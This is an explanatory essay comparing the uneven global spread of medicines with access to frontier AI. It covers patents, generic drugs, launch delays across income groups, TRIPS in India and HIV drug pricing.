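# What the unequal spread of medical breakthroughs teaches about access to frontier AI

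## Why compare frontier AI with medicines?

New medicines usually reach patients in rich countries first. Patients in poorer countries have often waited years for the same treatment, sometimes because of its price and sometimes because no nearby clinic could provide it. Governments, companies and donors have built tools to shorten the wait. People who work on artificial intelligence now ask whether those tools would also work for frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, including those not released to the public. Access here means being able to obtain, afford and effectively use a treatment or an AI system. Diffusion is the spread of a new treatment or technology through a population or across countries over time.

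### Forceps and seat belts

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two life-saving inventions, the obstetric forceps and the three-point seat belt, to show how much can depend on an inventor's willingness to share.

Obstetric forceps are a pair of curved blades that grip a baby's head and help it out during a difficult labour. Peter Chamberlen the Elder, a London surgeon who died in 1631, probably invented them, according to the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps*. The alternatives at the time included caesarean sections, which often killed the mother. Chamberlen's family kept the design secret for more than three generations, carrying the forceps to births hidden in a box and using them under drapery.

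The Chamberlens tried to sell the secret of their forceps. Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 to look for a buyer, but ruined his chances by attempting a delivery in which the patient died, according to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past*. The family sought a patent in the 1680s but failed to get one, according to the University of Houston. Their old house also contained a petition to the House of Commons. According to a letter printed in Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, the petitioner lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that he would disclose his method for a sum of money. Hugh probably sold something to a Dutch obstetrician, in 1692 according to the Science Museum Group, but Hektoen International (2025) reports that the buyer got only one of the two blades.

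Hugh's son, who had no male heir, let the design leak in the early 1700s. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar instrument he had invented independently. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that forceps became standard practice within a decade. The Science Museum Group describes slower adoption, saying that doctors knew about forceps by the 1730s but took time to use them widely.

The seat belt went differently. Nils Bohlin, an engineer hired by Volvo in 1958, designed a belt that crosses the chest and hips and fastens low beside the seat. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office says in *Life-saving invention* that it doubted whether the belt was new, since another three-point belt already existed. Volvo still obtained a patent and let every other car maker use it for free. Volvo Cars, in *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, says the company did this immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's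 *Nils Bohlin* places the decision around 1963, when all Volvos already had front belts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh put the lives saved in the United States alone at 250,000 to 350,000, and Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* gives at least a million worldwide. Free copying did not ensure that people accepted the belt, though. Volvo's own customers resisted it at first, and the company took until 1967 to persuade them that back-seat passengers needed one too.

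The contrast is a little unfair to the Chamberlens. Volvo could give away the design of one part and still sell cars, but the Chamberlens made their living delivering babies, and the forceps were the reason to hire them. A company that mainly sells the use of its AI model is much closer to the Chamberlens' position than to Volvo's.

### Who controls copying

New drugs and new AI models both require a large sum to develop before the company can sell anything, but each further unit costs little to supply. The cost of supplying one more unit, such as a pill or an AI query, is called the marginal cost. If development costs *F* and each unit costs *c* to make, a company that sells *q* units must charge at least *F/q + c* per unit to break even.

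Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and $50 per patient to make. To break even, the developer must charge $1,050 each if there are one million patients, or $150 each if there are ten million. A rival that copies the drug can sell it for a little over $50 because it didn't pay for the research. While the developer can keep that rival out, a patient who can pay only $60 goes without the drug, even though treating them would cost just $50.

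Real gaps can be far wider. Lenacapavir is a long-acting HIV drug from the American company Gilead. The campaign group ITPC's statement *Why the World Can’t Trust Pharmaceutical Companies to Ensure Global Access* gives its US price for treating drug-resistant HIV as $42,500 per person per year. It also cites expert estimates that other manufacturers could sell the drug profitably for under $100, falling to $41 at ten million courses a year. ITPC is hardly neutral about Gilead, but the gap would still be wide if either figure were well off. Some of that gap has to pay for research, including research on drugs that failed.

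Control over copying a drug usually rests on a patent, a time-limited right to stop others from making or selling an invention. Each country grants its own patents, and in return the inventor must publish how the invention works. Where a patent has expired or never existed, other companies can make copies of the drug, called generics. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, sets minimum standards for patents and similar rights. It also allows governments to issue compulsory licences, which permit the use of a patented invention without the owner's consent, normally for a payment. Member states may choose their own grounds for issuing one as long as they follow the agreement's procedural rules, according to Boston University (2025).

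Owners can also widen access themselves. A voluntary licence is a contract that lets another company make the owner's product, often only for listed countries. Under tiered pricing, a seller charges buyers or countries different prices for the same product, usually according to income. These countries are mostly sorted by the World Bank's low-, middle- and high-income groups, which are based on national income per person. For 2023, low-income countries were those with up to $1,145 per person a year, and high-income countries were those above $14,005, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025).

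With frontier AI, developers control copying mainly through secrecy. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI, can run the model. Leading developers therefore tend to keep the weights on computers they control and sell access to the model. Customers receive its answers, but not the weights, through an app such as ChatGPT or an application programming interface (API). An API connects the customer's own software to the model, and developers usually charge for it by the amount of text going in and out.

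The weights and training methods are trade secrets, which a company can keep indefinitely and has no duty to publish. Developers release some details, but Dennis and colleagues note that they rarely share everything another developer would need to repeat the training. Hosting also gives the owner fine control over who uses the model and how much. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) lists some of the means: price tiers, subscriptions that cap the rate of use, geographic market segmentation, and preferential terms for particular institutions.

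Secrecy only partly protects AI models. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these open-weight models are the closest thing AI has to generic drugs. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht cites reports that distillation partly explains the success of developers such as China's DeepSeek, which are six to nine months behind the frontier. He expects worry about distillation to make American companies and officials more reluctant to offer their best models abroad.

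### Three ways to benefit from AI

A nurse who asks a model about an unfamiliar set of symptoms benefits by using it, which requires a device, an internet connection, a model that handles the local language, and somebody to pay the bill.

A patient can also benefit from something AI helped to make, such as a new drug, without using an AI system. The patient then needs the drug to be affordable and a clinic to stock it. The history of medicines applies directly to this case, rather than by analogy, because a drug found with the help of AI has to pass through the same factories, patent offices and health systems as any other.

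Finally, people can share in the income that AI earns, for example through taxes or a fund that pays out part of AI companies' profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention one such proposal, a "Windfall Trust" for everyone alive. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer money to AI services of equal value, since they can spend it on whatever they need most. They add that large-scale redistribution from a single technology or industry would be unusual, and that many legal and practical questions are still open.

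People can have access to AI models without having access to what those models help produce, and vice versa. A country could have free chatbots on every phone and still wait fifteen years for a cancer drug that AI helped to design. A model that its developer judges too dangerous to release can still help to produce a vaccine that everybody gets. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that when a technology has both helpful and harmful uses and sharing the knowledge behind it is risky, developers can still share tools or services that improve people's lives.

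Dennis and colleagues also discuss sharing the means of building AI, such as compute, data and skilled people. This appeals to governments that do not want to depend on foreign suppliers. But it is expensive, and each of these resources is of little use without the others.

### Where AI differs from a drug

Each AI query uses compute, which is scarce. When a data centre is full, serving one user means making another wait. Even free access is rationed. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025, Google let developers make up to 50 free requests a day to its Gemini 1.5 Pro model through the API. Open-weight models are free to download, but running them still takes chips and electricity. The marginal cost of a short question is tiny, but an AI agent that works on a task for hours can use far more compute.

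Models also go out of date within months. A patient who receives an HIV drug ten years late, however terrible the wait, gets the same drug that patients in rich countries got, while someone who gains access to an AI model two years late gets one that its developer has probably replaced several times. An older model may be good enough for the nurse. In competition, though, being behind is itself the harm, as when a company has to defend its software against attackers with newer models.

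Medicines and AI also differ in the harm they can do to people other than the user. Most drugs mainly affect the person who takes them, though overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that endanger everyone. A capable AI model can help its user attack strangers. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a prominent advocate of AI for poor countries, ranks a bioweapon designed by a non-government group with open-source AI tools as a greater risk than a natural pandemic in his annual letter, reprinted in *Read Bill Gates’s 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026).

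So there can be a safety reason, with few parallels among drugs, for withholding a model. Hosted models are also easy to withhold because the provider can switch off access, which nobody can do with pills already on a pharmacy's shelf. The US government barred foreign users from Fable and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* and the Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* both treat this as a warning to any country that relies on American AI.

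The last difference is disclosure. A patent discloses how a drug works and sets a date after which rivals may copy it. A trade secret does neither. The forceps show that a secret can last a long time, but also that it can end when a rival invents the same thing independently. AI developers seem to catch up with each other much faster than Palfijn caught up with the Chamberlens, so secrecy may delay copying less than a patent does, provided rivals can get enough compute.

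### Who has drawn the comparison

Writers compare AI with medicines for different reasons. Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh use forceps and seat belts to introduce the moral claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. Others want a model for new institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that could contract for access to advanced AI on behalf of many countries. The paper's suggested models include Gavi, which funds vaccines for lower-income countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

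*Position* (2025) uses drug patents and the disclosures that go with them as a precedent. The paper proposes that regulators make AI companies release small "analog" versions of their frontier models, between 0.5 and 5 per cent of full size, so that outsiders can study them. The parallel is loose because a generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, whereas these small models would be weaker by design. They might help safety researchers a good deal but would do little for someone who cannot afford the full model.

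Gates draws on his foundation's work in global health. In a speech in Rwanda, *Paul E. Farmer Butaro Dialogues on Health Equity and Innovation* (Gates, 2026), he said that new tools do not matter unless they reach everyone who needs them, and that AI would stay in rich countries if left to its normal course. He wants overstretched African health workers to have AI from the beginning. In his annual letter, he argues that the market alone will not achieve this and that governments will have to lead.

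The most specific forecast is in Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells frontier AI, and he calls his predictions guesses. He starts by distinguishing between developing a cure and ridding the world of the disease, a distinction familiar in global health. After describing the treatments he expects AI to produce, he asks, "will everyone have access to these technologies?" He is less confident about access than about the inventions, because corruption, weak institutions and people's distrust of treatments hinder distribution.

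He is most hopeful about health. Top-down campaigns have eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio and guinea worm. They rely on mathematical modelling and logistics, which he thinks AI could do better than people. AI could also help invent things that are easier to deliver, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. He estimates that "maybe 50%" of AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of "powerful AI", by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He writes that even this would take a huge philanthropic and political effort, and that poorer countries would still lag at first.

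Amodei does not derive the 50 per cent from data, and his examples are favourable. An eradication campaign can end, but treatment for HIV or diabetes has to be delivered and paid for throughout a patient's life. His estimate also concerns treatments that AI might help to produce, and is little guide to who will be able to use the most capable models. But it can be compared with the long record of how quickly earlier treatments reached the poorest countries.

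## How unequally do new treatments spread, and for how long?

New essential medicines typically go on sale later in poorer countries. *Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024* (Wouters and Kuha, 2024) tracked 119 drugs from the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines across 75 markets. The median wait after a drug's first launch worldwide was 2.7 years in high-income countries, 4.5 in upper-middle-income countries, 6.9 in lower-middle-income countries and 8.0 in low-income countries. The gap between richer and poorer countries stayed much the same over the four decades.

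Amodei's guess that perhaps half of AI's health benefits will arrive within five to ten years looks ambitious against that record, because those years have to cover inventing the treatments as well as delivering them.

The wait for a single drug varies a lot between countries. *Timing of launches of essential medicines across the world* (Kuha, 2025) reports that simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, went on sale in the United States in September 1987. The median wait across the markets was 2.2 years, but Bangladesh got the drug only in January 1999. The sample leaves out drugs for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, Ebola and neglected tropical diseases, which attract a lot of donor money, so the medians mostly describe drugs that depend on commercial demand, such as those for cancer and heart disease.

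### Drugs that never arrive

When Wouters and Kuha stopped counting, 13 per cent of the possible launches (one drug in one market) had still not happened. That share is much larger among new drugs in general. In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016) followed 642 drugs across up to 76 countries. The drugs had first gone on sale between 1983 and 2002. A launch counted when a drug's active ingredient first appeared in a country, whether the original company or a copier sold it. Only 41 per cent of the possible launches had happened after ten years, and still less than half after twenty.

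| Countries | Years until a quarter of drugs had launched | Launched within ten years, all drugs | Launched within ten years, priority drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 9.0 | 27% | 39% |
| Middle-income | 4.1 | 39% | 51% |
| High-income | 2.0 | 47% | 63% |

A country does not always lose out when a drug isn't launched there, because it may already have a similar drug or few people with the disease, and some drugs offer little benefit. Only about 60 per cent of the 642 drugs reached even the United States, Germany or Britain. But low-income countries still trail by 24 percentage points in the last column of the table, which covers drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed as a priority because they might be a significant improvement.

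More recent figures for cancer drugs look worse or about the same, depending on whether one compares differences or ratios. Meng Li of Tufts Medical Center and colleagues found 568 cancer drugs that first launched between 1990 and 2022, of which 35 per cent reached only one country, according to HealthDay's *Availability, Timeliness of Availability of New Cancer Drugs Vary* (2024). High-income countries went from an average of 0.5 new cancer drugs a year in the early 1990s to 8.7 in 2022, while upper-middle-income countries went from 0.1 to 1.5, according to The ASCO Post's *Global disparities may exist in availability, timeliness of new cancer drugs*. The difference between the two groups grew from 0.4 drugs a year to 7.2, but the ratio was between five and six to one at both dates. Countries in lower income groups got hardly any new cancer drugs.

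Even countries that help to test a drug often wait for it. Chris Lee of Yale University and colleagues looked at the trials behind 172 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2018. Of 77 countries with public records, only 11 had authorised every drug they helped to test within five years of US approval, according to HealthDay's *Countries involved in US clinical trials do not gain timely access*. This is a generous measure of access, because it counts a drug as accessible once a regulator permits its sale. Under international ethics guidelines, people who bear the burdens of research should share in its benefits, as the researchers note in Clinical Leader (2025).

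### Why companies launch late

A company that launches a drug in a new country has to get regulatory approval, set up distribution and tell doctors about it. Sales in a small or poor market may never cover these costs. A company selling generic copies faces most of the same costs, so it may stay away too. Cockburn and colleagues therefore expected patents to bring drugs sooner, because a seller without rivals can recover its costs more easily, and price controls to delay them.

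In simulations of drug launches, it takes 8.9 years for a quarter of new drugs to reach a low-income country with neither patents nor price controls. Patents on the drugs themselves, lasting at least 18 years, shorten this to 6.1 years, while strict price controls lengthen it to 11.4.

These estimates could be misleading if the countries that chose strong patents differed in other ways that attracted drug companies. To address this, the researchers used features of each country's politics that should affect its laws but not directly affect drug launches, such as how hard it is to change policy. The estimated waits then became 2.7 years with patents and 19.8 years with price controls, so the direction of both effects is much more certain than their size. The main results also held when the researchers dropped all high-income countries from the sample.

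In the earlier example, a drug cost $50 per patient to make, and the patent priced out a patient who could pay only $60. But these results suggest that without a patent, there might be no company willing to bring the drug to that patient's country.

However, a launch only means that somebody in the country can buy the drug. Drugs arrived sooner in countries with more unequal incomes, and Cockburn and colleagues think the likely reason is that these countries have a wealthy elite who can afford new drugs. The study did not measure prices or count patients, so it can't show whether patents led to more people getting treatment. Its data also come from a time when patent laws differed widely. Most countries have since adopted the 20-year standard in TRIPS, so few governments still have the choice the study examined.

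Health systems also mattered. Countries that spent a tenth more of their national income on health waited about 5 per cent less. Once the researchers accounted for this spending, income per person made little difference. Waits were 31 per cent shorter in countries that had adopted the World Health Organization's list of essential drugs. The researchers couldn't tell which features of these health systems attracted companies.

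### From launch to use

A drug can be on sale for years before many people take it. Mao, Urli Hodges and colleagues (2025), in *Development, launch, and scale-up of health products*, studied how 59 products, including vaccines, drugs, tests and bed nets, spread in low- and middle-income countries. The median time from a product's first launch in one of these countries to 20 per cent uptake across them was 3.8 years, or 5.0 years without the Covid-19 products. A quarter of the non-Covid products took 21 years or more. These figures are rough because about 16 per cent of the data were missing, and the researchers filled many of the gaps with typical values for similar products.

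Patients also need someone to pay for their drugs. *Accessibility of Biologic Drugs in Morocco* (2026) looked at biologic drugs (those made using living cells) that won international approval between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 13.7 per cent were available in Morocco, and patients could claim reimbursement for only about a tenth of those. The average delay after US approval can only include drugs that have arrived, which matters when comparing its 3.75 years with the eight years above. Wouters and Kuha's medians don't have this flaw because their statistical method treats a missing drug as one the country is still waiting for.

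### Who gets treated first

Within countries, too, good medical care often goes first to people who need it less. Julian Tudor Hart, a doctor in a Welsh mining village, named this pattern in *The inverse care law* (Tudor Hart, 1971), where he wrote that the availability of good care "tends to vary inversely with the need for it". He added that the law operates more fully where market forces have more influence over care. He was a fierce critic of market forces in medicine, as Warren (2018) notes in *Julian Tudor Hart*. But he was writing about Britain, where the National Health Service had treated patients largely free of charge since 1948, so he did not think removing the price was enough to fix this.

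The inverse care law describes who has care at a given moment, while the inverse equity hypothesis is about how that changes after something new arrives. *Explaining trends in inequities* (Victora, Vaughan and colleagues, 2000) proposed that new public health programmes reach richer families first and poorer ones only later, so the gap in health widens at first, then narrows once the rich have gained about as much as they can and the poor begin to catch up. *The inverse equity hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2018) added that as coverage rises, the poorest end up as the only group still behind.

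Some of the Brazilian evidence came from the city of Pelotas, where researchers examined every baby born in the city's hospitals in 1982 and in 1993 and interviewed the mothers (Victora, Barros and Vaughan, 2000, *The impact of health interventions on inequalities*). Few places have such complete records of rich and poor families 11 years apart. But two dates are a weak test of this hypothesis, because it allows a gap to widen, hold steady or narrow depending on how far a programme has spread.

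In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities*, Phelan, Link and Tehranifar (2010) point out that large gaps in death rates between social groups have persisted at similar levels since at least the early nineteenth century, even though the main diseases have changed. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan argue that this is because money, knowledge, power and social connections are useful against almost any disease. Money that once paid for clean water, for example, can now pay for a specialist. Link and Phelan therefore call social and economic position a "fundamental cause" of health inequality.

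This theory is compatible with the inverse equity hypothesis. The gap in the use of each treatment may close within a decade or two, but the rich may still stay healthier throughout, because by then they are already using the next treatment.

### Statins and schooling

Statins, the family of drugs that includes simvastatin, arrived in the late 1980s and gave researchers a good chance to test these ideas. Rich Americans used to have higher cholesterol than poor ones, partly because they could afford more meat and butter. Virginia Chang and Diane Lauderdale compared national health surveys from 1976–80, 1988–94 and 1999–2004, and found that by the last survey poorer Americans had the higher cholesterol. Levels fell in every income group, but twice as far among the wealthy as among the poor, according to Medical Xpress' *Use of statins favors the wealthy, creating new social disparities in cholesterol*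 (2009).

Fox News' *Statins creating a social gap in cholesterol levels* reports that the wealthiest group was 70 per cent more likely than the poorest to be taking a statin. Medical need doesn't seem to explain the gap. *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health*, a review of such studies, quotes Chang and Lauderdale's finding that people with higher incomes used statins more even after accounting for need.

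Chang told reporters that the results did not prove that statins caused the reversal. The results also don't isolate the effect of income. Americans with higher incomes tend to have more schooling and better insurance too, and any of these could help a person see a doctor who prescribes a statin.

Economists have looked at schooling more directly. Glied and Lleras-Muney (2003), in *Health Inequality, Education and Medical Innovation*, start from a simple model in which better-educated people adopt medical advances sooner. Suppose the best available medicine improves at a rate λ per year, and a person with education *e* gets each advance *w(e)* years late. The level of medicine that reaches this person at time *t* is then

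A(t) = T₀ × e^(λ(t − w(e)))

where T₀ is the level of the best medicine at the start, and the e before the bracketed exponent is the usual mathematical constant (about 2.718). If medicine improves by 2 per cent a year, a person who is five years behind gets medicine about 10 per cent below the best. If it improves by 20 per cent a year, the same delay leaves them 63 per cent below it. Frontier AI improves quickly, so by the same arithmetic a short delay in getting it can matter a lot.

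The model predicts wider gaps between more and less educated people for diseases where medicine has advanced faster. Glied and Lleras-Muney tested this on 55 groups of diseases and 81 types of cancer, measuring progress by new drugs and by changes in survival and death rates. Their results generally supported the prediction, though not on every measure.

A later version of the paper made a stronger case that education was the cause, using early twentieth-century laws that made some Americans stay in school longer than others. Glied and Lleras-Muney again found that better-educated people had a larger survival advantage in diseases where there had been more medical progress, and that recent progress had a greater effect than older progress. This fits the idea that a gap opens when a treatment is new and then shrinks.

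More schooling also leads to better-paid jobs, and in the United States those often come with health insurance. So even a sound estimate of education's effect doesn't show how education helps. Lleras-Muney and Lichtenberg (2002) dealt with part of this problem in *The Effect of Education on Medical Technology Adoption* by accounting for income and insurance, and found that better-educated people in a 1997 survey were still more likely to use newer drugs.

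Some new drugs spread evenly from the start. In *Socioeconomic Differences in the Adoption of New Medical Technologies*, Goldman and Smith (2005) traced two classes of blood-pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, through 25 years of American surveys and found no evidence that either reached better-educated patients first. Price may be part of the reason, since Chang noted that statins typically cost more than blood-pressure drugs. She expected cheaper generic statins to help poorer patients most, because these patients often find it harder to lower their cholesterol through diet and exercise.

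### A delay or permanent exclusion?

A gap that is still widening may close later, or it may never close. Suppose a new treatment eventually reaches 90 per cent of both a rich and a poor group, and that each group's uptake follows an S-shaped curve:

uptake = 90% / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − m)))

Here *t* is the number of years since launch and *m* is the year in which a group reaches half of its final uptake. In the first case, *m* is 5 for the rich and 12 for the poor, so the poor follow the same path seven years later. In the second case, most of the poor never get the treatment. Their uptake levels off at 15 per cent, perhaps because only that share has insurance, and reaches half of that level in year 6.

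| Year | Rich group | Poor group, delayed | Gap (points) | Poor group, mostly excluded | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.4% | 0.6% | 15.8 | 1.8% | 14.6 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 2.6% | 42.4 | 5.7% | 39.3 |
| 8.5 | 76.7% | 13.3% | 63.4 | 11.7% | 65.0 |
| 12 | 87.4% | 45.0% | 42.4 | 14.3% | 73.1 |
| 20 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 1.6 | 15.0% | 75.0 |

The two cases look almost the same for about the first eight years. In year 5, the poor group that will mostly miss out is slightly ahead of the one that will catch up. A researcher who surveyed people in year 8.5 would find a gap of about 64 points in either case and could not tell whether it was about to close.

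A second survey a year later would help, especially if it measured uptake in the poor group. That uptake would have risen from 13 to 20 per cent in the delayed group, but only from 12 to 13 per cent in the excluded one.

The statin surveys ended in 2004, when statins had yet to spread widely across all income levels, as Medical Xpress reported. They therefore cannot show whether the gap that had opened later closed. Repeated surveys have found some gaps narrowing. In the United States, the difference in use of combination HIV drugs between college graduates and people who had not finished high school fell from 27 percentage points in 1996 to 14 in 1998.

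A gap in access can do great harm even if it eventually closes. In the delayed case, the poor group misses an average of 6.3 years of treatment per person (90 per cent of seven years). If the treatment is a drug that lowers cholesterol, some of those people will have heart attacks while they wait. Many of those who need a treatment at launch will die before they get it if their disease kills within seven years.

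## How did patents and generic copies shape drug prices?

Until the 1990s, a company could often copy a new drug legally in a country that didn't grant drug patents. In the middle of the twentieth century, half the members of the Paris Convention, the main international patent treaty, refused to grant patents on drugs, farm technologies or both, according to *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (Baker, 2025). Many of these countries were in Europe. India later adopted a similar policy, and its companies supplied cheap copies to patients in much of the world.

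### India before and after TRIPS

India inherited a British patent law and replaced it with the Patents Act of 1970. From April 1972, nobody could patent a drug there. A company could patent its process for making one, but only for seven years, and a rival that found another process could sell the same drug immediately. *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals*, by Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia, explains that the law was meant to build up an Indian drug industry and give Indians cheap medicines.

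Subsidiaries of foreign companies dominated the Indian drug market in 1970. By 2001 Indian-owned companies led it, and many had become major exporters. Patent law was one reason, along with government controls on drug prices and limits on foreign ownership. Competition became intense, with 75 Indian companies selling the antibiotic ciprofloxacin in 2000, when it was still under patent in the United States.

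Drug companies in rich countries wanted stronger patent protection abroad. They and their governments first sought it at the World Intellectual Property Organization, but talks stalled because poorer countries wanted more freedom to copy. Baker describes how they then took the matter to the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization. Countries that joined had to accept TRIPS, which requires them to grant patents in every field of technology, including drugs, for at least 20 years.

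TRIPS took effect on 1 January 1995. Developing countries had five years to comply, and those that had no product patents, such as India, had ten. The least developed countries got a longer exemption for drugs, which is still in force. By 2005 nearly 95 per cent of countries had product patents, according to *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries* (Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal, 2016).

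India used the flexibility that TRIPS allowed to limit drug patents. It did not have to protect drugs patented elsewhere before 1995, which included the first HIV drugs. To patent a new version of such a drug in India, an applicant had to show that it worked significantly better. India's Supreme Court rejected the Swiss company Novartis's claim for its cancer drug Glivec on this ground in 2013, although more than 40 countries had granted the patent. An Indian company that had invested in making a drug before 2005 could keep selling it after someone else received the patent, as long as it paid the owner a "reasonable royalty".

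### What a simulation predicted

Before India changed its law, Chaudhuri and colleagues tried to estimate what full patent protection would cost Indian patients. They used monthly prices and sales from 1999 and 2000 for four quinolone antibiotics, including ciprofloxacin, to estimate how readily buyers switched between products when prices changed. They then removed every Indian-made version from their model and calculated what the remaining foreign sellers would charge.

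The calculation depends on a standard result in economics. A seller that is free to choose its price makes the most profit when

(p − c) / p = 1 / ε

where *p* is the price, *c* is the marginal cost, and *ε* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Foreign-made ciprofloxacin had dozens of Indian competitors, so buyers could easily go elsewhere and *ε* was about 5. At most 19 per cent of the price was therefore profit. In the simulation without Indian copies, the price rose to about five times its old level. By the formula, that corresponds to an *ε* of only about 1.2.

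In the simulation, prices of the foreign products rose by 100 to 400 per cent, and India lost a total of about $450 million a year on one family of antibiotics. Price controls that held the foreign products at their old prices would have reduced the loss only to $305 million, because about two-thirds of the harm to consumers came from the disappearance of the Indian products. Their disappearance probably did so much harm because Indian companies supplied many more pharmacies, so a patient might not find the foreign version at any price. If foreign companies expanded their distribution to fill this gap, the remaining loss would be about $144 million.

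Supporters of TRIPS had argued that patients could avoid high prices by switching to similar drugs. The simulation gives this argument some support when only one of the four drugs loses its Indian copies, since patients switch to Indian versions of the others. But when all four drugs lose their Indian copies at once, the harm to consumers is more than twice the total harm from removing each drug's copies separately.

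The estimated harm to consumers in the worst case was 17.8 billion rupees, with a standard error of 12.7 billion, so the true figure could be far smaller or far larger. In Pakistan, where foreign subsidiaries had the market largely to themselves, ciprofloxacin cost about seven times as much as in India, so a fivefold price increase seems plausible.

Foreign companies would have gained only about $53 million a year from all this. India would have lost more than eight dollars for each dollar they gained, which makes patents in poor countries look like an expensive way to pay for research. The study did not estimate the value of any new drugs that might result, but few of the industry's new drugs had been for poor countries' diseases. *Drug Development for Neglected Diseases* (Trouiller et al., 2002) found that only 16 of the 1,393 drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for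 tropical diseases or tuberculosis.

### What happened to Indian prices

India began granting drug patents in 2006. Duggan and colleagues followed about 1,000 drugs from 2004 to 2011, when roughly a third had at least one patent. They compared how each drug's price changed after it was patented with how other drugs' prices changed over the same months. This method works only if patents did not coincide with price changes that would have happened anyway. The researchers had good reason to assume this, because companies could not predict when the patent office would decide or what it would accept, and prices were steady in the two years before a patent.

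The average price rose by only about 3 per cent, and the data rule out an average rise of more than 5.3 per cent. In the United States, by comparison, patented drugs cost about three times as much as generic versions. The average number of companies selling each patented drug hardly changed, from 14.6 in early 2006 to 14.7 in early 2011.

Drugs with only one seller in 2005 were an exception. Their prices rose by about 20 per cent, although the evidence for the difference between them and other drugs is fairly weak.

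Sales also held up on average, but perhaps not for the newer drugs that matter most. Among 46 drugs that US regulators had approved between 1996 and 2004, sales fell by about 24 per cent after a patent was granted, compared with drugs whose applications were still pending. Prices in this group rose by only about 6 per cent, which is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Some copies may have become harder to find, as the simulation predicted. With so few drugs, the drop could also be largely due to chance.

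In *Intellectual Property Rights and Access to Innovation*, Kyle and Qian (2014) compared drug launches, prices and sales in 60 countries between 2000 and 2013, using differences in the countries' TRIPS deadlines. Patented drugs cost more, but the difference was smaller in poorer countries. Drugs without a patent were unlikely to launch, which agrees with the work by Cockburn and colleagues on earlier launches. Patented drugs that launched also sold in larger quantities, perhaps because their owners had more reason to promote them.

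| Type of study | Data | Effect of patents on price | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation for India | Four antibiotics, 1999–2000 | Up 100–400% | All Indian copies vanish, by assumption |
| Before-and-after comparison in India | About 1,000 drugs, 2004–2011 | Up about 3% on average, and about 20% for drugs with one seller | Little change in the number of sellers |
| Comparison across 60 countries | 2000–2013 | Higher, but less so in poorer countries | Launch more likely, with larger sales |

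### Why the simulated and measured harms differ

The simulation and the Indian price data describe different events. Chaudhuri and colleagues asked what would happen if every Indian copy disappeared, but the law India passed let companies already making copies keep selling them if they paid a royalty. A patent changes prices much less when 14 competitors are still selling the drug.

The government could also control prices or issue a compulsory licence. It used these powers sparingly during the study period, but Duggan and colleagues suggest that the threat of them may have discouraged large price increases. The simulation paper had predicted much smaller effects if India used such measures.

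Some of the difference may come from how the later study identified patents. The researchers searched patent documents for drug names and could not always tell a strong patent on the drug itself from a weak one, such as a patent on a slow-release tablet. Including weak patents would make the average effect look smaller.

The 3 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to drugs invented since 2005. No Indian company was already making these drugs when the patents were granted, so none has an automatic right to continue. Duggan and colleagues think the 20 per cent increase for drugs with one seller may be a better guide. Even that could be too low, because it compares one seller without a patent to one seller with a patent. Suppose a lone seller raises a drug's price from $100 to $120 after getting a patent, but without the patent, rivals would eventually have entered and pushed the price down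 to $40. The before-and-after comparison would show a 20 per cent increase, although patients would eventually be paying three times as much as they would have without the patent.

New drugs also did not reach India at a noticeably higher rate after 2005, at least at first. Patents had hardly raised prices, so they gave foreign companies little new reason to launch drugs there.

### HIV drugs, from $10,000 to $45

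HIV drugs are an example of how competition between generic makers can lower prices. In 1996 doctors in rich countries began to treat HIV with combinations of drugs, which turned a fatal disease into a manageable one. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by 47 per cent within a year. The treatment cost more than $10,000 per person per year.

South Africa had more people with HIV than any other country. In 1997 about 13 per cent of its adults had the virus, and the drugs cost $1,000 a month, while the average monthly income was around $220, according to Kwan (2021), in *What Can a 1998 Lawsuit Teach Us About Vaccine Inequality Today?* That December, President Nelson Mandela signed a law that allowed parallel importing, which means buying a company's patented drug in a country where it is cheaper and bringing it in without the company's permission.

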